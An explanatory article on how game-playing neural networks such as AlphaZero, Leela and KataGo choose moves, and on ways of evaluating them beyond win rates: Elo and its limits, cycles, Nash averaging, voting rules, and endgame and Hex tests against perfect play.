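# Understanding and evaluating game-playing neural networks beyond win rates

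## How game-playing networks choose moves

Game-playing neural networks learn board games such as chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, over millions of games. The best of them play well above the level of any human. Developers usually report that strength as a win rate, or as a rating calculated from wins, draws and losses. These figures rank programs but give little idea of what a network has learned, where it fails or how it reaches a particular move, so researchers have developed several other kinds of evidence. Understanding that evidence takes some knowledge of how these systems work, which is much the same for most of the main ones.

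According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned at first from databases of recorded games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) presented AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi with the rules as its only starting knowledge. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. KataGo is an open-source Go program that surpassed an earlier AlphaZero replication with about a fiftieth of the computation in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). It was the strongest publicly available Go program when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) appeared.

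Stockfish comes from an older tradition of chess engines that rely on very fast search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that most observers still consider Stockfish the strongest engine, with Leela often a close second and sometimes ahead in tournaments.

### Too many games to search

Chess, shogi and Go are games of perfect information because both players see everything, unlike in Stratego, where each side hides the ranks of its pieces. In principle, a program could follow every continuation to the end of the game and work backwards to the best move. Tables built this way give the best move in every chess position with six pieces or fewer. The full games are far too large for this approach, and their size can be measured in two ways.

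A game's size can be measured by the number of positions that can arise or by the number of different games that can be played, called the size of the game tree. *Learning to Play* puts the number of positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which makes 3^361 arrangements, or roughly 10^172, some of them illegal. The game tree is far larger because many orders of moves lead to the same position, and each order counts separately. In 1950, Claude Shannon estimated that chess has 10^120 games, based on about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves over 40 pairs. Go has around 250 legal moves a turn, so games of 150 moves alone would number about 10^360.

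In 2017, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second. At that speed, visiting every possible chess position once would take more than 10^31 years. A program therefore has to choose a few continuations to examine, and judge positions long before the game ends. In AlphaZero and its descendants, a neural network does both.

### From the board to layers of numbers

A network takes numbers as input, so the position must first be converted into numbers. Silver and colleagues encoded a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. Each side has one grid for each of the six types of piece, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Two more grids record repetitions. The stack includes these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, plus seven grids for information that can't be read from the placement of the pieces, such as castling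 rights. Their encoding for Go uses only 17 grids.

The network then puts these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a Leela network with 15 layers and about 95 million weights. Each layer of that network produces 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in total, and no programmer decided what any of them should stand for.

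AlphaZero and the original KataGo use convolutional layers. A convolution computes new numbers for each square from a small window around it, typically three squares by three, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Silver and colleagues argue that this design suits Go because the game's rules are the same all over the board and concern adjacent points. It suits chess less well, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in a single move. With three-by-three windows, information spreads one square per layer, so it takes seven layers to get from h8 to a1. The small window is a problem even in Go, because a ko (a capture that the players could repeat forever if the rules allowed it) makes distant parts of the board affect each other. Wu therefore added layers to KataGo that take averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point.

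Leela's newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models. They treat each square as a token, that is, as a unit with its own list of numbers, and any square can receive information from any other within one layer. The parts that move the information are the attention heads. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, set out the calculation. From the activations of each square, the head computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector. To find how much square i should take from square j, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j and divides by the square root of the vectors' length:

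e(i,j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each receiving square. The head also computes another vector for every square, and square i receives the weighted sum of these vectors. If the head gives h8 a weight of 0.9 for a1, most of what a1 receives through that head is information about h8. The 15-layer Leela network has 24 such heads in each layer.

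Monroe and Chalmers plotted these weights for a network of 243 million parameters. Most heads followed the movement of one kind of piece, so a square drew information from squares a bishop's, knight's, rook's or king's move away. One head always gave its weight to the opponent's queen. Another, in the later layers, picked out the pieces that could move to the square receiving the information. The plots show routes along which information can travel, but not whether a given route affects a given move. The piece-movement heads, for example, kept their patterns even after the piece in question had left the board.

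In the later design by Monroe and colleagues, a summary of the whole position also shifts the attention weights. In one head, this component covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in it. Leela with this network gained over 100 Elo points on Leela with a convolutional network of similar size. (Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them, and 100 points correspond to an expected score of about 64%.)

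### Policy and value

The network computes two outputs from the activations of its last layer, a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates the expected result of the game from the current position. Leela's policy starts as a table of 64 by 64 scores, one for each pair of starting and destination squares, with extra scores for pawn promotions. The program removes the illegal moves and rescales the rest to add up to 1. AlphaZero's value is a single number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). Leela's network instead gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. When the program needs a single number, it subtracts the loss probability from the win probability.

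Monroe and Chalmers give an example from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Black could trap a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4. Their network gave the advance a policy of 37% and estimated Black's chances at 40.3% win, 54.1% draw and 5.6% loss, a value of about 0.35. They then removed a white pawn on b2, which made the trap fail. The policy for the advance fell to 4.76% and the value to about 0.12, even though White had one pawn fewer. The network produced each policy and value in a single pass, without the program examining later positions.

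A program can play from these outputs alone, either by taking the move with the highest policy probability or by computing the value after every legal move and choosing the best. Full engines also run a search outside the network, exploring possible continuations by calling the network on many future positions.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo all use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions from the one on the board, called the root, by adding one position at a time. Sandmann and colleagues describe each round of Leela's version as follows.

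1. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest selection score, then does the same in the position that results, and continues until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. It calls the network once on that position. The policy supplies a starting probability, the prior, for each move available there, and the value estimates the result. If the game is already over by checkmate, stalemate or a drawing rule, the program uses the exact result instead.
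3. It carries the value back up the path to the root, changing the sign at every step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Each move on the path gains one visit, and the program updates the average value of all evaluations below that move.
4. When it has used up its search budget, meaning the number of positions or visits allowed before it must choose, it plays the root move with the most visits.

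The selection score in the first step decides where the effort goes. For a move a in position s it is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN(s,b) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value found below the move so far, P is the move's prior, and N is its number of visits. The sum under the root sign is the total number of visits to all moves b in the position. The first part of the formula favours moves that have done well. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has visited little, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate. The constant c sets the balance between the two parts. Wu used 1.1 in KataGo, and in Leela c grows slowly with the number of visits.

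In an invented position with c = 1.5, the search has made 100 visits so far. Of these, 80 went to a quiet rook move, 4 to a knight sacrifice, and 16 to moves whose scores are too low to matter here. The rook move has a prior of 0.60 and an average value of 0.20. The sacrifice has an average value of 0.10 and a prior of either 0.05 or 0.10.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Score |
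|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook move | 0.60 | 80 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 81 = 0.111 | 0.311 |
| Sacrifice, low prior | 0.05 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.150 | 0.250 |
| Sacrifice, higher prior | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.10 × 10 / 5 = 0.300 | 0.400 |

The search visits the rook move next if the sacrifice has a prior of 0.05, but visits the sacrifice if its prior is 0.10 and nothing else changes. To get the next visit, the sacrifice needs an average value above 0.161 at the lower prior, but only above 0.011 at the higher one. If the averages stay the same, the search will visit the rook move another 51 times before it visits the low-prior sacrifice. When a sacrifice's benefit appears only several moves later, the search has to follow that line repeatedly before the average can rise, and a small search budget may run out before then.

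Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every turn and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. In 2017 it evaluated positions using a weighted sum of human-designed features, such as material and king safety. Like most modern engines, it now uses a small, fast neural network instead. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the 2017 version of Stockfish. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging evaluations, as AlphaZero does, suits a large network because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas alpha-beta search can carry the largest error up to the root. They did not separately test this explanation of AlphaZero's results.

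### Where the policy and the value come from

AlphaZero starts with random weights and improves by self-play, that is, by training on games that the system plays against itself. For every move in these games it runs a search, of 800 rounds in AlphaZero's case, and picks the move in proportion to the visits. It stores each position with the share of visits that each move received, π, and with the final result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

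(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where v is the network's value and p its policy. (A further term, omitted here, keeps the weights small.) The squared difference pulls the value towards the game's result. The sum is lowest when the policy matches the visit shares, so the policy moves towards what the search found. The new network guides the next searches, which yield better targets, and the loop repeats. AlphaZero's chess training ran through 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialised processors.

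A game provides much less training data for the value than for the policy, because it yields only one result but a set of visit shares for every move. Wu therefore had KataGo run a full search on only a quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest, which let it finish more games in the same time. Only the turns with a full search went into the training data.

A weakness of the loop is that a move with a low prior may get few visits, which keeps its prior low. In the invented position above, the sacrifice began with a prior of 0.05 and received 4 of 100 visits, so training would lower its prior to 0.04. Wu notes that when all moves have equal values, their visits are roughly proportional to their priors, so the policy learns little new. AlphaZero and KataGo therefore add random noise to the priors at the root during training. KataGo's formula takes 75% of the prior and 25% of the noise,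 so a noise value of 0.25 on the sacrifice would raise its prior from 0.05 to 0.10, the value it needs to get the next visit.

In informal tests, Wu found that even with noise, some good moves received a poor first evaluation and then no further visits. To address this, he forced a minimum number of visits to each root move that had already received any, then removed the extra visits from the training target unless the move had turned out well.

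A policy trained this way predicts how a search would distribute its visits. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that this is only a noisy stand-in for the best move to play without search. The selection rule makes the search keep visiting any move with an appreciable prior until its visit count catches up, so the policy learns to give some probability to moves that the search would never play. The training games also come from play with search, so a network that plays without it reaches positions that were rare in training.

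A network can also train on self-play games generated beforehand. Monroe and colleagues trained their strongest Leela network on a fixed set of games from an earlier run, in which a previous network searched 600 positions per move.

Other networks have the same two outputs, or similar ones, but learn from different data. As Sandmann and colleagues note, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations in 2024 so that it could play without search. Such a network approximates another program's evaluations and can reproduce their errors. The Maia networks learn from human games and predict which move a player of a given rating would choose. A policy probability of 0.05 in Leela therefore predicts that a search would spend about 5% of its visits on the move, while in Maia it predicts that about 5% of players at the given rating would choose it.

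### What a win rate leaves open

When AlphaZero played matches at one minute per move, it could examine close to five million chess positions before each move. In training it used 800 rounds of search per move, and the policy on its own needs only a single pass through the network. People call all three "AlphaZero", but a win rate for one does not carry over to the others. A win rate also depends on the opponent, since a different opponent might steer for lines that the policy rates too low to explore. It does not show in which positions the program is strong, because the program's games pass through a minute part of the 10^47 or 10^172 positions that exist. Nor can readers tell from a win rate whether the network already ranked the winning moves first or the search found them after the network had ranked them low.

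## Win rates and ratings

Because a win rate depends on the opponent, people who test chess and Go programs mostly compare them by Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for human chess players.

### From results to ratings

For players i and j with ratings r(i) and r(j), the expected score of i against j is

E(i,j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.50, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. The formula is easier to follow in odds. A lead of 400 points stands for odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points for the fourth root of that, about 1.78 to 1. If A is 100 points ahead of B and B is 100 points ahead of C, the odds multiply to 3.16 to 1, so A should score 76% against C. Elo assumes that this multiplication works for any three players. Multiplying odds is the same as adding rating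 differences, so researchers call results that fit the assumption additive.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the actual score minus the expected score. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives 16 or 32 as the usual constant. With 16, a player who is 100 points ahead gains 5.8 points for a win and loses 2.2 for a draw or 10.2 for a loss, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings settle where each player's expected total score equals its actual total score. Many different tables of results have the same totals and therefore produce the same ratings.

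Elo ratings leave out some information, such as how often a player draws. A player who wins 64 games out of 100 and loses 36 scores 64%, and so does a player who wins 28, draws 72 and never loses. Elo puts both 100 points ahead of their opponents.

Ratings also have sampling error. If two equal players play 100 games without draws, each player's score will fall between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such matches, a range of about 70 rating points either way. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to 7 points takes 10,000 games. Draws reduce the error because they make results vary less. Over 100 games, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points for the player with 64 wins and 36 losses, but 2.2 for the one with 28 wins and 72 draws.

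Ranking a group of programs takes more games, since every comparison has to be correct. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) derives how many games are enough to guarantee a given level of confidence. For ten programs whose win rates against any shared opponent differ by at least five percentage points, the formula gives about 7,200 games per pairing at 95% confidence. Halving the difference quadruples the number. Since testers rarely know these differences in advance, the paper also proposes a procedure that adds games only for pairings still in doubt.

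Ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable, however many games are played within each pool. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool changes no prediction, and the pool's overall level depends on the starting rating its organisers chose. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, note that the international chess federation FIDE and the United States Chess Federation use different starting ratings and different update rules. Two online chess servers, FICS and Lichess, use refinements of Elo called Glicko and Glicko-2, which also track how reliable each rating is. Using players who hold ratings in more than one system, Sanjaya and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between Lichess, FIDE and US ratings. A program that has played only other programs cannot be placed on the human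 scale this way.

### When the differences do not add up

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of win rates that Elo ratings cannot fit. A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. A could beat C that often if, say, C always chose an opening that A had learned to refute. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 points and a 52% win rate to a lead of 14, so A should be 49 points above C and beat C in 57% of games. The actual win rate of 90% corresponds to a lead of 382 points.

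Ratings fitted to all three results cannot match them all exactly. If all pairs play equally often, the best fit puts A 122 points above B and B 99 points above C. It predicts 67% for A against B, 64% for B against C and 78% for A against C, each 12 percentage points away from the actual result. The fitted ratings change if some pairs play more often than others, as the following calculation for the same three players shows.

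| Pairings that take place | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| A–B and A–C | 35 | 347 | 382 |
| A–C and B–C | 368 | 14 | 382 |
| All three, equally often | 122 | 99 | 221 |

B's lead over C is 14 or 347 points depending on who plays whom, though nobody's play has changed. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever results are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. They also proved that each fixed schedule leads to exactly one set of final ratings, provided that it links all the players, so more games on the same schedule will not correct the problem. Their model leaves out draws. The dependence on schedule is awkward for any rating list whose organisers mostly pair players of similar strength.

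Copies of a player distort ratings in much the same way. Lanctot and colleagues calculate that Elo's prediction for A against C drops to about 63% when the pool contains ten copies of B. Each copy adds one pairing in which A scores 55% and one in which C scores 48%, and together these outweigh the single pairing between A and C. Successive versions of one network often play alike, so they could have the same effect.

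Every row of the table has A, B and C in the right order, but Elo can get the order wrong too. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes such cases. Suppose X beats both Y and Z in 55% of games, while Y beats Z in 95%. X is better than either opponent, but its two scores add up to 1.10 and Y's add up to 1.40. When all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks players by these totals, so it puts Y first, 77 points above X. With X still at 55%, Y ranks above X whenever Y beats Z in more than 65% of games. If the pool contains eight copies of Y, however, X has the highest total and ranks first.

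There is no cycle in either example. The results are transitive, meaning that a player who beats a second player, who in turn beats a third, also beats the third. They simply don't add up. Bertrand and colleagues deal with such cases by giving each player two numbers, u and v, and setting the logarithm of the odds that i beats j to

u(i)·v(j) − v(i)·u(j)

If every v is 1, this is ordinary Elo. If the v's are positive but differ, the expression equals v(i)·v(j)·(u(i)/v(i) − u(j)/v(j)). The ratio u/v then acts as the rating, and v controls how decisive a player's games are. X can have the highest ratio and still play close games because its v is small. In tests on results from several games, including chess and StarCraft II, this method predicted the outcomes of new pairings better than Elo did.

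### Cycles and multidimensional Elo

In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so no ranking fits. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing. Game-playing programs can form such cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues found one in published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network beat one that relied on its policy network, which beat Zen, which beat the version with the value network.

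To represent cycles, they extended Elo by giving each player two further numbers, x and y, alongside the rating. On a scale where ratings are natural logarithms of odds, their multidimensional Elo sets the log-odds that i beats j to

r(i) − r(j) + x(i)·y(j) − y(i)·x(j)

The numbers x and y can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. The sum of the last two terms is positive when j's arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's, and negative when it is less than half a turn clockwise. For rock-paper-scissors, all three ratings are equal and the arrows are a third of a turn apart. If each arrow has length 2, the formula gives a 97% probability that rock beats scissors, and the same for scissors beating paper and paper beating rock. More pairs of numbers can represent more complicated patterns.

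| Pairing | Recorded win rate of the first | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) – AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) – Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen – AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while the extended version gets all three right. But the extended version was likely to do better, because it fits two more numbers per player and the predictions are compared with the recorded results rather than with new games. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) points out that it also gives each player several numbers instead of one, so they don't show which player is best. The extended version also doesn't solve the problem of copies.

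### Treating results as votes

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each comparison as a vote instead of predicting scores. If A beats B in a game, that counts as a vote for A over B. When programs are compared across many tasks, the ranking of all the programs on each task counts as one ballot. The evaluator then counts the votes for each pair and applies a voting rule.

If A, B and C from the earlier example play 100 games per pair, A has a majority of 10 votes over B and 80 over C, and B has a majority of 4 over C. A is the Condorcet winner because it has a majority over every opponent. Several voting rules always put such a player first. A stays first under these rules if ten copies of B are added, because it has a majority over each of them. The same rules put X first in the example from Bertrand and colleagues. However, the resulting order can't be used to predict that A will score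 90% against C.

A cycle has no Condorcet winner, so maximal lotteries, the rule that Lanctot and colleagues prefer, assigns probabilities to the players instead. These probabilities define a random mixture of players that no other player or mixture would beat by a majority on average. The three Go programs have majorities of 40, 100 and 20 votes per 100 games, following the cycle in the order of the table. The resulting probabilities are 62.5% for AlphaGo with the value network, 25% for Zen and 12.5% for AlphaGo with the policy network. To rank a larger pool, the evaluator removes the players with a positive probability and repeats the calculation with the rest, so the members of a cycle end up on the same level.

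One might want a voting rule to rank any Condorcet winner first, and to ensure that a player who wins in two separate batches of games also wins when the batches are merged. No rule that always names a definite winner guarantees both. Maximal lotteries, which don't always name one, do. Lanctot and colleagues tested some of the rules on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. For each of 50 random splits of the data, they ranked the players using most of the games and checked how well the ranking predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others. Copeland's rule, which scores players by the number of opponents over whom they have a majority, did best and clearly beat Elo. Borda did worse than Elo. The test did not include maximal lotteries, and its results may not carry over to two-player games such as chess or Go.

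### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar calculation, called Nash averaging, which is based on a game between two people. Each person chooses a program from the pool without knowing the other's choice, and the two programs play. The people may choose at random, with any probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither person can do better by changing only their own, and here it gives a mixture of programs that no program in the pool beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most even one. A program's Nash average is its average result, in log-odds, against that mixture. Marris and colleagues note that this is the same idea as a maximal lottery, which researchers in several fields have discovered independently.

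Rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of rock shows what the method is for. Here a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, because the log-odds of a certain win are infinite.

| Choice | Mean result, one rock | Mean result, two rocks | Nash weight, one rock | Nash weight, two rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second rock | – | 0 | – | 1/6 |
| Paper | 0 | +1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

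Each choice's mean score covers the whole pool, including a tie with itself. With two rocks in the pool, paper beats both and its mean rises to +1/4, while scissors loses to both and its mean falls to −1/4. Paper now looks best, although the game hasn't changed. The Nash weights of the two rocks add up to one third, the same weight that one rock had before. Every choice still averages zero against this mixture, so all of them stay equal.

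When results are transitive, the mixture contains only the best player, or several players if they tie for best, and every other player's Nash average is its result against the best player. In the earlier example, the mixture contains only A, and C ranks far below B because it does much worse against A. The results between B and C no longer affect either player's Nash average.

One objection to Nash averaging is that it may rate many players as equal. All the players with a positive weight have the same Nash average, so a cycle of ten programs produces a ten-way tie. Marris and colleagues defend this as intended, arguing that a rating should not separate strategies that beat each other in a circle. However, the tie doesn't help a tester who has to choose one of the ten programs.

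The result also depends on which players are in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues applied the method to eight learning programs that played 54 Atari video games, with one side choosing the program and the other choosing the video game. Four programs tied for first place, and only four of the video games had any weight in the result. Then they added the scores of a human player and of a player who pressed buttons at random. The human joined the tie for first, one of the four programs dropped out, and three of the four video games with weight were different from before. Under a voting rule, adding these two players left the order of the original eight almost unchanged. This test matched programs with video games, but the calculation is the same when programs play each other.

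Small changes in the results can also change the weights a lot. In a three-player example that Balduzzi and colleagues themselves give, two players have half the weight each, and the slightest further change in the results moves all of it to one of them. Real win rates have sampling error, so such a jump could be due to chance.

Elo is still widely used despite its faults. Lanctot and colleagues described it in 2023 as the most common way to compare game-playing programs, and the developers of Leela's newer transformer network still reported their gains in Elo points in 2026. Elo ratings are easy to update after every game and can be used to predict results between players who have never met, whereas Nash averaging starts from a table with a result for every pairing. How much Elo's faults matter in practice depends largely on how common cycles are among strong players.

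### Where cycles are common

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that in games people enjoy, strategies of middling strength often beat each other in cycles, while the best and worst strategies rarely do. It pictures the strategies as a spinning top, where height represents strength and the width at each height represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. There are many ways to play moderately well, each with its own weaknesses, but few ways to play nearly perfectly or to lose to everyone.

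"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses strategies that nobody would play. Each player fills their own half of the board with stones, in an order that encodes an identification number, before the game is decided. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table agreed beforehand, and the player listed as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof does not show that cycles become rarer among stronger strategies.

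For that they relied on experiments with about 1,000 players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and 3×3 Go. They created the players from standard search programs, changing the search depth or number of simulations to vary strength and the random seed to vary style. They also included some players that tried to lose. After computing the results of all pairings, they found the Nash mixture, set its members aside as the first cluster, and repeated this with the remaining players until none were left. The clusters were largest at medium strength and small at both ends. In 3×3 Go, even the top cluster had more than one member, so cycles did not vanish there. In Blotto, a game theorists use to study how to divide forces between battlefields, the clusters kept growing towards the top.

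The shape affects training. In simulations with these tables of results, Czarnecki and colleagues repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a small group of strategies with one that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through strategies, but groups above a certain size nearly always reached the strongest ones. A program that trains only against its latest version may likewise improve against that version without getting better overall.

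Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in human chess, using databases of over a billion games from Lichess and FICS. They sorted players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as a single strategy, and averaged the results between every two bands, with each band playing both White and Black. They computed clusters and also counted cycles of three, in which one band beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Both measures peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. Most players are also rated in that range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that people get stuck there because they meet so many styles that can counter their own.

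Their method leaves room for doubt. A band contains thousands of people with different styles, so a cycle among bands is weak evidence that styles beat each other in cycles. Neighbouring bands are nearly equal in strength, so chance can decide which comes out ahead. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can never produce a cycle. These gaps are most likely among very weak and very strong players, so filling them this way may explain part of the narrowing at both ends.

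Neither study included chess or Go programs as strong as Leela or KataGo, so the idea that cycles are rare at their level is an extrapolation from small games and human players.

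## Positions with known answers, with and without search

Ratings compare programs only with one another, so even the top program in a pool may be far from perfect. In some positions, however, the right moves are known from exact calculation, so testers can count a program's mistakes. If they test the network both with and without search, they can also tell which mistakes the search corrects.

### Chess endgames

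Endgame tablebases give the best move in every chess position with few pieces and record whether the position is a win, a draw or a loss under best play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) note in *On the Road to Perfection* that these tables cover all endgames with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

They compared Leela with the tables in all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, more than 20 million positions. They kept only positions in which at least one legal move would spoil the result. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win counted as correct. The two networks came from the same training run. The weak one had gone through only 60 updates from random weights, and the strong one was the best version up to May 2021. Each network chose moves from its policy alone and then with 400 simulations (rounds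 of Monte Carlo tree search). Their counts work out to the following numbers of mistakes per 100,000 positions.

| Pieces besides the kings | Weak, policy alone | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, policy alone | Strong, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 8,546 | 620 | 150 | 1.8 |
| Queen against rook | 8,932 | 237 | 254 | 2.9 |
| Rook against rook | 7,296 | 251 | 10 | 0 |
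| Pawn against pawn | 10,034 | 882 | 441 | 8.9 |
| Pawn against queen | 10,411 | 1,087 | 142 | 0.3 |
| Pawn against rook | 11,663 | 1,099 | 240 | 3.6 |

Over these six endgames, the strong network's policy made a mistake in about one position in 430, and 400 simulations reduced this to one in 29,000. With three pieces on the board, the strong network with search made no mistakes. Search did not make up for poor training, since the weak network with 400 simulations still erred 3.6 times as often as the strong network without search. The weak network with search did slightly better than the strong network without it only in queen against rook.

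Endgames with a pawn on each side were the hardest for the strong network, with or without search. In queen against rook, where draws are rare, its policy chose a wrong move in 2% of the draws but only 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also grouped these positions by how far away the mate was (for draws, the mate that would follow a wrong move). The policy erred most often at distances that few positions share. This suggests that training included too few such positions, although Haque and colleagues did not count how often each kind came up in the training games. With 400 simulations, the remaining mistakes were all in positions where the mate was far away.

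A larger search budget nearly always helped. In winning positions with a pawn on each side, the error rate fell from 0.44% for the policy alone to 0.010% at 400 simulations, 0.0033% at 800 and 0.0015% at 1,600. But search did harm in some individual positions. In one, White could win by advancing a pawn, and the policy ranked that move just ahead of a king move that only draws (35.6% against 34.8%). The value, however, was higher after the king move (0.15 against 0.11), so the search favoured it. Leela played the drawing move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations and switched to the pawn move only from about 2,700, once the tree was deep enough to confirm the win.

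The opposite happened in a queen endgame, where the policy slightly preferred a drawing move. The value was 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move, so a few simulations corrected the choice. A small search can therefore improve or worsen the policy's choice, depending on whether the value is accurate.

These error rates give every legal position the same weight, including many that wouldn't arise in sensible play, so they don't predict how often Leela would spoil an endgame in a real game. They also don't measure whether it makes progress toward a win. A program could preserve its win at every turn and still end up with a draw under the rule that allows one after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

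### Perfect play as a zero point

Hex is small enough for testers to compare whole games with perfect play. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Elo ratings normally have no fixed point, so Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, provided one by setting MoHex's rating to zero.

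Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. Paired versions played 1,024 games against each other, and the best also played MoHex. The players swapped colours in each pair of games, so nobody could score more than 50% against perfect play in the long run. A rating of −50, which Jones treats as almost perfect, corresponds to a score of 43%. The best networks matched MoHex on every board size, and matching it on the 9 by 9 board took a little under three hours of training on one graphics card.

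From random play up to perfect play, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. A network trained with twice as much computation as its opponent therefore won about two thirds of their games. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

In training and in these matches, every network used a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then took networks trained for the 9 by 9 board and varied the search from one position to 512. With ten times as much computation in training, a network could use about a fifteenth as much in search and play equally well. For example, if a network needs 450 positions per move to reach a certain rating, a network of the same size with ten times as much training should need about 30, and one with a hundred times as much should need about two. More training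 can't reduce the search below one position, at which the network plays without search.

Jones had expected search to need less compute than training, because search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices across all of them. But a developer trains a program once, while the program searches at every move, so extra training saves compute overall if the program will play many games. Jones measured this trade-off between training and search on small Hex boards, and left open whether other games follow the same pattern.

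### Nim and the problem of parity

Networks that match a perfect player from the opening position may still make mistakes in positions that their own games never reach. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert if it plays a best move in every position that can arise. They looked for a gap between champions and experts in Nim, which has a simple and complete solution.

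A Nim position consists of several heaps of counters. On each turn a player takes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. A player can work out who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and counting the ones in each column.

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
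|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 2 (even) | 5 (odd) |

When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses against perfect play if every column has an even number of 1s. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even, which here means taking the whole heap of nine. Any reply changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd, and the first player can then make them all even again.

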